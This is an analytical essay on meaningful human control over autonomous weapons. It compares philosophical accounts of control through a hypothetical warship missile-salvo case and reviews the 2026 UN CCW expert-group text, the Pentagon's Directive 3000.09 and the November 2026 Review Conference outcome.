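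In 2013 Article 36 asked for adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. A year later the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, asked that commanders also have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody could call back a thrown rock. They are right that a standard almost no weapon has met can't identify what is new about autonomy. But the ability to abort matters more for a weapon that can switch targets in flight, which a rock can't do.

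### Four accounts of control

Roff and Moyes list four elements of control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People answer for what happens, to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes apply these elements before, during and after the use of force. During a war, they want human control over each attack at the tactical level, because the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A general's order to clear a region would not be enough. After finishing one attack, a weapon could not begin another until a person had judged and ordered it. Roff and Moyes admit that the law doesn't specify how far apart targets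 can be, or how long an attack can last, before one attack becomes two.

Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armed forces already used without much controversy. They concluded that control has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and trainers have taught people to use it properly. One person does not need to know everything. A pilot, for example, may rely on colleagues who chose the target, but each person is responsible for their own part.

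In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two more abstract conditions, which Wood quotes. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Wood notes that these can include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one relevant person. This condition must hold even if nothing goes wrong, so it differs from tracing blame to an earlier failure. Both conditions build on a 1998 theory by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the mechanism that produces it is their own and responds to reasons.

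Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because the weapons can't follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood objects that a thermostat can't do this either, yet it is still under its owner's control. If an office is too cold for a visitor with an illness, the thermostat can't detect this, and the owner is at fault for forgetting the visitor. The example is a good objection to requiring the machine itself to weigh moral reasons. It is a weaker objection if the owner counts as part of the system, because the system then responds to the right reason when the owner turns up the heat.

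Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, derive three roles for people from three common objections to autonomous weapons:

- As a *fail-safe actor*, a person keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive damage. This role answers the worry that machines will break the laws of war.
- As an *accountability attractor*, a person stays close enough to the decision to be criminally responsible for it. This role is meant to close the responsibility gap.
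- As a *moral agency enactor*, a person makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers. This role protects human dignity.

Control is meaningful only if people fill all three roles in every case. But Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single rule for all weapons, and adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. (Patriot's automatic mode, level 6 on Sheridan's scale, is level 4 here.)

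| Level | Division of work | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By international agreement, for example against military targets that people have already chosen in planning |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | By international agreement, only for defence against objects such as missiles and shells |
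| 5 | Software selects and attacks within limits that people set earlier | Not allowed, unless the time and area are so narrow that the choice of target is still the person's |

Under the default, the burden of proof is on whoever wants more automation. An exception would be an "if-then" rule that depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Civilians or friendly forces nearby, software that has learned its behaviour, and the ability to search an area for a long time are all reasons for stricter control.

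### A missile salvo with one friendly aircraft

Suppose eight anti-ship missiles are approaching a warship whose defences are in automatic mode while a friendly fighter is returning. The fighter's IFF reply doesn't reach the display, and the software labels the aircraft as a ninth missile. One officer can veto any engagement.

If the officer has 30 seconds before the system fires at the fighter, and a check takes 10 seconds (the low end of Bertuccelli's estimate for Patriot), the officer can check three of the nine tracks. Choosing at random gives a one-in-three chance of checking the fighter. A display that listed the least certain track first could make it almost certain that the officer checks the fighter, but only if the software had rated that track's identification as uncertain. The officer must also be able to veto fire on a single track, because switching off the whole system would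 save the pilot but leave eight missiles unopposed.

None of the four accounts discusses this exact case. The table shows what their conditions would plausibly require here.

| Account | Display | Crew | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Shows whether the system is working properly and what else is in the airspace | Can intervene in time, or has another safeguard that can | Understands the weapon and the airspace, orders this particular attack and answers for it |
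| Horowitz and Scharre | Gives enough information for a lawful decision | Knows from training how automatic mode can fail | Makes an informed, conscious choice to activate it |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Lets evidence that a track is friendly change what the system does | Enters facts that the sensors miss, such as a returning flight | Understands what the system can do and what is morally at stake, unless someone else in the chain does |
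| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Gives data and reasons that people can understand, with colours for certainty | Has a usable veto and training against automation bias | Uses automatic mode only against missiles and under agreed conditions |

Horowitz and Scharre's account is the most permissive. Their examples of meaningful control include defensive systems of this kind, which at least 30 countries had in 2015. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to activate them and watching them while they run. But Horowitz and Scharre consider an operator's information sufficient if the operator can judge that the action is lawful. The laws of war chiefly protect civilians and people who can no longer fight, not a navy's own pilots from its mistakes, so a commander could pass this test without knowing that friendly aircraft were nearby. The requirement for testing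 and training would then have to protect the pilots, and it could do so only if testers had tried the system with friendly aircraft among missiles.

A footnote in their paper gives the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of a malfunction for which possibly nobody is responsible. But Patriot is a supervised defensive system, and the paper otherwise treats human control of such systems as adequate.

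Roff and Moyes would mainly ask what the commander knew. A commander who switched on automatic mode knowing that fighters were returning and that the IFF was unreliable would have understood the risk and could answer for taking it, but one who believed the sky was clear would have lacked accurate information about the situation. Roff and Moyes allow intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", so an automatic block on firing into a return corridor could count. Destroying one salvo is plausibly a single attack, but leaving automatic mode on for the next six hours would be harder to describe that way.

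The tracking condition is difficult to apply to a single error. When the IFF works, the system responds to the right reason, because an encrypted reply stops the shot, but when the IFF fails, it doesn't. If one failure were enough to break the condition, no fallible system could meet it. Someone therefore has to decide in which situations the system must respond correctly and how often, since the two conditions don't specify a rate.

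Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably not allow automatic mode here. Their exception covers defence against objects in a "sufficiently structured" setting, and airspace with returning fighters doesn't qualify. By default, they would require a person to choose each target, which is unworkable against eight missiles. The commander would therefore have to keep aircraft out of the sector or limit automatic mode to tracks that no aircraft could produce.

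In a footnote to the 2019 report, Amoroso and Tamburrini concede, as an exception, that some defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow, and suggest using colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known missile. The colours help only if the officer has time to look at them. Without that time, the officer can't act as a fail-safe, although their own theory says that people must fill that role in every case. The officer would then have a veto but no time to use it, and the pilot's safety would depend on the decision to switch on automatic mode.

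### Certifying the weapon

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings draws a more radical conclusion from people's slowness, proposing to replace meaningful human control, which she calls ill-defined, with "meaningful human certification". She writes that even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, and that people under time pressure fail to consider all the relevant information.

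One of her two cases is the shootdown of two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The pilots of two F-15 fighters mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. Someone on the radar aircraft overhead had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

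Her other case is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. Planners had days or weeks, but the CIA supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process didn't catch the mistake. The intended target, a warehouse, was about 500 yards away.

Cummings would require certification at two layers. At the strategic layer, people decide that a target is legitimate and under what conditions a weapon can attack it. At the design layer, tests must prove that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people would in similar circumstances. She thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. As of 2019, she thought no weapon relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets met it. She would also end the legal protection that American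 manufacturers have against claims over battlefield accidents.

Her proposal concerns offensive weapons, and she accepts that defensive systems have to fire without waiting for a person. Her standard is still useful for the warship because it requires evidence, whereas people can disagree about what "meaningful" means. Getting that evidence would take many trials, because if a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is still about 3/n. Showing that it mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile would take about 3,000 trials without an error, and fewer than one in a million would take about three million. Simulators could run that many, but the result would hold only if the simulated radar faults, flight paths and IFF failures resembled the real ones.

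Accuracy testing would not have prevented the deaths in the embassy bombing, because the weapon went where people had sent it. Cummings acknowledges that mistakes happen at the strategic layer, but argues that it is at least clear who is accountable for them. Test results must also reach the crews, which did not happen with Patriot before 2003.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also reply to arguments of this kind that a machine that does better than people on average can still make mistakes a person would easily catch. Researchers have found images that made learning systems mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. When there is time, a person and a well-tested machine may therefore do better together than either would alone. This reply is strong for an attack that can wait ten minutes, but weak for the 30-second salvo.

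### Setting the limits before launch

If nobody can judge well during an engagement, commanders might make their judgments beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would prepare one with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people who know the operation. It would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather the weapon can handle, the missions it may carry out and the records it must keep, as well as the commander's aims and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what.

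The preparation matters more than the document. Devitt proposes that commanders rehearse fast engagements in slow motion, so they can reason through each decision, and speed up slow operations, such as weeks of underwater surveillance, so they stay alert. In the warship example, the team could replay the salvo with a silent friendly aircraft in it and decide in advance what the system should do. Aegis doctrine statements already do part of this by setting the conditions for automatic fire before an attack.

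Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives are not linked to the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and people can't discuss every possibility. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine won't change its instructions. But a battle, like a patient's condition, can change even when the instructions don't.

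Another weakness of her analogy is that a patient's directive has authority because it concerns the patient's own body, whereas a commander's directive concerns other people, who haven't consented to it. The comparison supports careful planning, but it doesn't show that planning can authorise a killing in the way that consent authorises a doctor to withhold treatment.

Wood argues that a commander's control before launch can be meaningful even if nobody can supervise or stop the weapon afterwards. He uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In Wood's view, people need to be in the policy loop.

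Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander could reduce what might go wrong by keeping it away from farms and building sites, using it at night when drivers are at home, limiting its range and running time, and requiring several sensors to agree before it attacks. If the commander understands the weapon and can foresee roughly what it will do, Wood calls it a "will-extending" system. An unlucky hit on a bulldozer would then no more show a lack of control than a grenade that kills an unseen civilian.

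He contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, whose users hand their judgment to a machine. His example is AI decision support, where the machine gives its recommendation first and automation bias inclines the user to accept it. On this view, a reviewer who approves a computer-selected target every 20 seconds may have less control than a commander who spends a day planning an attack by a weapon that nobody can call back. This usefully challenges the idea that having a human in the loop is always safer. But the two categories can overlap, since the commander may have planned the attack with software that recommended the area and the targets.

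Wood also argues that requiring control over "individual attacks" amounts to a disguised ban, because it would outlaw defences that have to fire at missiles without a separate decision for each one. This overstates what Roff and Moyes require, since they accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects. Wood also quotes a later statement by Roff that meaningful human control was never about "direct physical control" of weapons. Their disagreement is about how much time and space a single human decision can cover.

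His standard is unclear about whether meaningful control requires competence. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it with gross negligence, but elsewhere he says that competence is essential and that users must be able to foresee what a weapon will do. If the blind shooter has meaningful control, the term excludes very little. The competence requirement is the better test, and the warship's commander would fail it if he didn't know that the IFF was broken.

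### When the situation changes

Limits set in advance work best when little can change before the weapon acts. Suppose that a civilian vehicle enters the target area once every ten hours on average, at random. The chance that at least one enters while the weapon is searching is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the average number of arrivals an hour and t is the search time in hours. With λ = 0.1, the chance is about 1 in 600 for a weapon that searches for one minute. For a weapon that searches for nine hours, as Israel's Harpy NG can when it hunts for enemy radars, it is 59 per cent. The commander could have been equally careful in both cases.

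Amoroso and Tamburrini make the point more generally, using the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. To know that they have this control, commanders must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they had in mind. They can be confident of this when a weapon operates for a minute over an empty stretch of sea, but not when it operates for an afternoon in a town.

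The British anti-tank missile Brimstone gives this argument some practical support. It uses the same kind of radar as Wood's imaginary weapon and can search for targets inside a box the operator has drawn. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that an early version, which worked only in this way, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could pick out the target with a laser. The case shows only that one experienced user found limits set in advance insufficient in a war among civilians.

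Earlier judgment can replace later judgment only if someone foresaw the change and the weapon can detect it. A directive can make a missile abort if it detects a red cross, or make a ship's computer hold fire on any track inside a return corridor. But on the day of the Gettysburg shootdown, any rules the crew had written that morning would have relied on an outdated plan and a failing IFF.

Spreading judgment over the life of a weapon makes it more likely that somebody knows the crucial fact, but not more likely that the person who needs it does. Wood points out that operating procedures, limits on deployment and targeting settings have always distributed control among many people. In a 2025 account of joint responsibility, Miller divides responsibility in a similar way. In the warship case, a developer may know that the software confuses descending jets with missiles, a planner that jets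 are returning, and a technician that the IFF keeps failing. If the commander needs all three facts, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of reaching him, he has only a 73 per cent chance of getting all three.

Wood's argument also assumes that users act in good faith and keep a weapon within its limits. Good faith may not be enough in a long war. The Army originally advised against using Patriot's automatic mode, but as confidence in the system grew, that advice lapsed without anyone needing to act in bad faith.

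One remedy is to make every advance decision expire. Automatic mode could revert to human approval after a set time, when the IFF fails a self-test, or when the flight plan changes, unless the commander renews it. To renew it, the commander would have to make a new judgment close to the moment of firing, but nobody would have to check nine tracks in 30 seconds. The risk is that a salvo could arrive just after automatic mode lapsed, when the defence would respond more slowly.

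## What states have agreed on human control

Governments have discussed human control of weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than ten years. On 4 September 2026 an expert group there agreed on elements for a possible international instrument on autonomous weapons, and on 21 November governments allowed two more years to develop the instrument. They have not decided whether it will be binding. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, and governments disagree about what to add to those laws.

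### What the law already requires

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) summarises the three main duties that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) places on people who decide on an attack. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be.

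The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties most fully. Article 36 also requires states to review whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the United States accepts some of its rules as customary law and reviews new weapons under its own policy.

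"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The protocol doesn't specify how long a check should take, what a display must show or how well an operator must understand the equipment. A bad display can therefore make the duty easier to satisfy. A captain has little excuse for missing that an aircraft is climbing when the console shows it, but can feasibly check less in the same few seconds if the console shows only a bare number.

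The protocol also classes a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Commanders can apply this rule only if they know there is doubt, but the standard track symbol shows almost none of the evidence for a track's identity. Lawyers who review a new weapon could examine its interface, but Article 36 doesn't require them to. They check whether using the weapon would be illegal, and a lawful missile can still depend on poor classification software, as Patriot's did in 2003.

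### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is much more specific about displays and operators. Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told the Geneva expert group in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, so the directive sets no minimum.

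The directive's interface rules are more concrete. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must teach commanders and operators what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. The directive also aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. These include friendly fire, which humanitarian law mostly leaves to each country's own rules.

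The directive normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. It exempts operator-supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for manual control, provided the defences target objects, not people. Aegis and Patriot do this kind of work. The case for the exemption is reasonable, because armed forces have used such defences for decades and may need them urgently. But the exemption also means less scrutiny for the kind of system that killed allied aircrew in 2003. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's rules on interfaces, testing and training.

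Those rules were in force in December 2024, yet Gettysburg's watch team did not know that the ship's IFF was failing. Public accounts do not show whether anyone had applied the requirement for status feedback to the IFF equipment that supplied the ship's displays.

The directive may have changed since then. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a U.S. senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision could compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions without replacing them. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the new version by December 2026.

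### Where states disagree

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Most states in the talks want autonomous weapons to remain under "meaningful human control" at all times. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the American delegation, the United States objects that the phrase means different things to different states and so can't serve as a legal requirement. Philosophers disagree about whether an air defence system in automatic mode would meet it, but the wording the United States prefers, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise.

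Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure that armed forces obey the law, but wants each state to choose its own methods. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records Russia as saying that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. At the same meeting, China said that it supports further rules within the convention, adopted by consensus. China's 2022 working paper distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which people can't stop once they start, from acceptable ones, which people can suspend at any time. This distinction would probably not restrict most existing weapons.

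The human role was the hardest subject in the expert group's last session. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one of its debates, the British delegate treated a person's judgment about an attack's expected effects as the legally important step, and control measures, including limits on the weapon and where it operates, as ways to put that judgment into practice. Israel similarly argued that people can exercise judgment by designing a weapon, choosing its settings and planning its mission, without supervising it continuously.

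Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. It argued that in air defence, threats may arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. This is a fair objection to requiring a veto in every engagement, but it doesn't apply to the earlier decision to switch on automatic mode.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the same meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon. The ICRC treated limits on targets, area and duration as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, while Canada thought states should choose among such measures according to context.

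Unlike Russia and the United States, the ICRC wants a binding treaty. In a working paper for the session, ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a bridge becomes a military objective only through its location or use, which can change after launch.

This restriction would help with targets that change, but it wouldn't prevent misidentification. Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a purely military and lawful category of target.

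### The report of September 2026

The expert group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that in 2023 the group concluded that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of autonomous weapons' operations and train operators adequately. The group then received a three-year mandate to write "elements of an instrument". Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a single draft that delegations revised at each session.

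The chair told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the report states adopted requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The report also specifies how people exercise that control and judgment, and includes measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the affirmation that the law requires human control and judgment.

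The new word order makes it easier to count a built-in limit, such as a boundary the weapon can't cross, as control. Earlier drafts had "human judgment and control", which Israel thought many would read as continuous human control of a running system. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human, and Britain answered that human mechanisms were only one part of control. Just Security reports that the draft before the final session already stated that the requirement "does not imply constant direct human control", and on the last day Türkiye put a similar understanding on record.

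A second change, more relevant to displays, weakened the requirement that people understand the weapon. Under the December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations, partly through realistic simulations and training for operators and "those in the responsible chain of command". According to another United Nations transcript, the chair told delegations on 3 September 2026 that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text now required only that people *can* understand the weapon. In 2003 the Patriot tactical director could have understood, but did not, what an order to ready the launchers would do in automatic mode.

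Human Rights Watch reports that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version dropped the draft's references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A working paper by the ICRC (2026) had linked these last four qualities to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. They were also the part of the draft most relevant to a commander who must judge a computer's conclusion. An explainability rule might have led designers to show why software had classified a track as a missile.

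Human Rights Watch also objects that the final text covers only humanitarian law. The chair's phrase seems slightly broader. Britain had supported such wording during the talks because it thought the wording would cover all the relevant obligations.

### The Review Conference

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called for the convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years, to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations.

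The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend what legal form it should take. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

Press reports name the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules, and Khaama Press, citing Reuters, adds Israel. Russia also slowed the talks, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block an agreement.

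Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). She acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate". Opponents of binding rules avoided a commitment to them, but the expert group now has to produce an instrument, although Russia had asked in September for it to remain a forum for discussion.

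More states have supported negotiating some kind of instrument than have supported negotiating binding rules. By September, 76 states, including 70 of the convention's parties, had backed negotiations on binding rules, and press reports put the number at about 100 in November. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiating "an instrument", which could be binding or non-binding. The Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. These resolutions can't bind states, but the Assembly doesn't need consensus to pass them, so supporters could use a vote there to start treaty talks outside the convention. The states with the most advanced weapons could stay away from those talks, however.

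The convention also allows a majority of its parties to call a conference on a new protocol, as Just Security points out. The 70 parties are a majority, but a conference would help them only if no single state could block the result.

### Would the agreed text reach the known accidents?

On the last day of the September talks, the chair stated for the record that a weapon falls under the text if it "is capable of" selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, whatever its designers mainly intended. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he also explained that a system falls under the text if people choose only a class of targets and the system picks individual targets within it. On this reading, the text would cover Patriot and Aegis because both have automatic modes, though coverage alone would not prevent accidents.

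| Case | Who chose to fire | Covered by the text? | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain | Yes, because Aegis can fire automatically | Little; people identified the target and decided |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The crew, after the computer's classification | Yes | Possibly the training or the classification criteria |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | The system, after an order to ready the launchers | Yes | Possibly training on what orders do in each mode |
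| Flight 752, 2020 | The operator | Only if the unit could also fire without him | Little; he fired without the contact that procedure required |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain | Yes, as with Vincennes | Little; people took unknown tracks for missiles |
| Lavender and Maven | Human reviewers and commanders | No, if the software only recommends targets | Nothing |

The text is weakest where a person decides using bad information. The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg exercised plenty of human judgment, and requiring more of it would not have corrected a wrong altitude report or a failing IFF. The text also ties control to compliance with the law, which would be a poor basis for demanding better protection of friendly aircraft. The American rules on interfaces and unintended engagements are more relevant to these cases, although they are national policy that the Pentagon can change.

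Software that only recommends targets falls outside the text because a person intervenes before the attack. Humanitarian law still requires that person to do everything feasible to verify the target. States discuss such software in other forums. Just Security mentions three international summits on military AI since 2023, and GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the UN held its first informal exchanges on the subject in June 2026. None of these meetings has produced binding rules.

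American targeting doctrine may make the boundary harder to maintain. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision foresees a move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The Geneva text would probably cover targeting software that could start an attack while a person only watched. It would not cover the same software if a reviewer had to approve each target, even if the reviewer took only 20 seconds and checked almost nothing.
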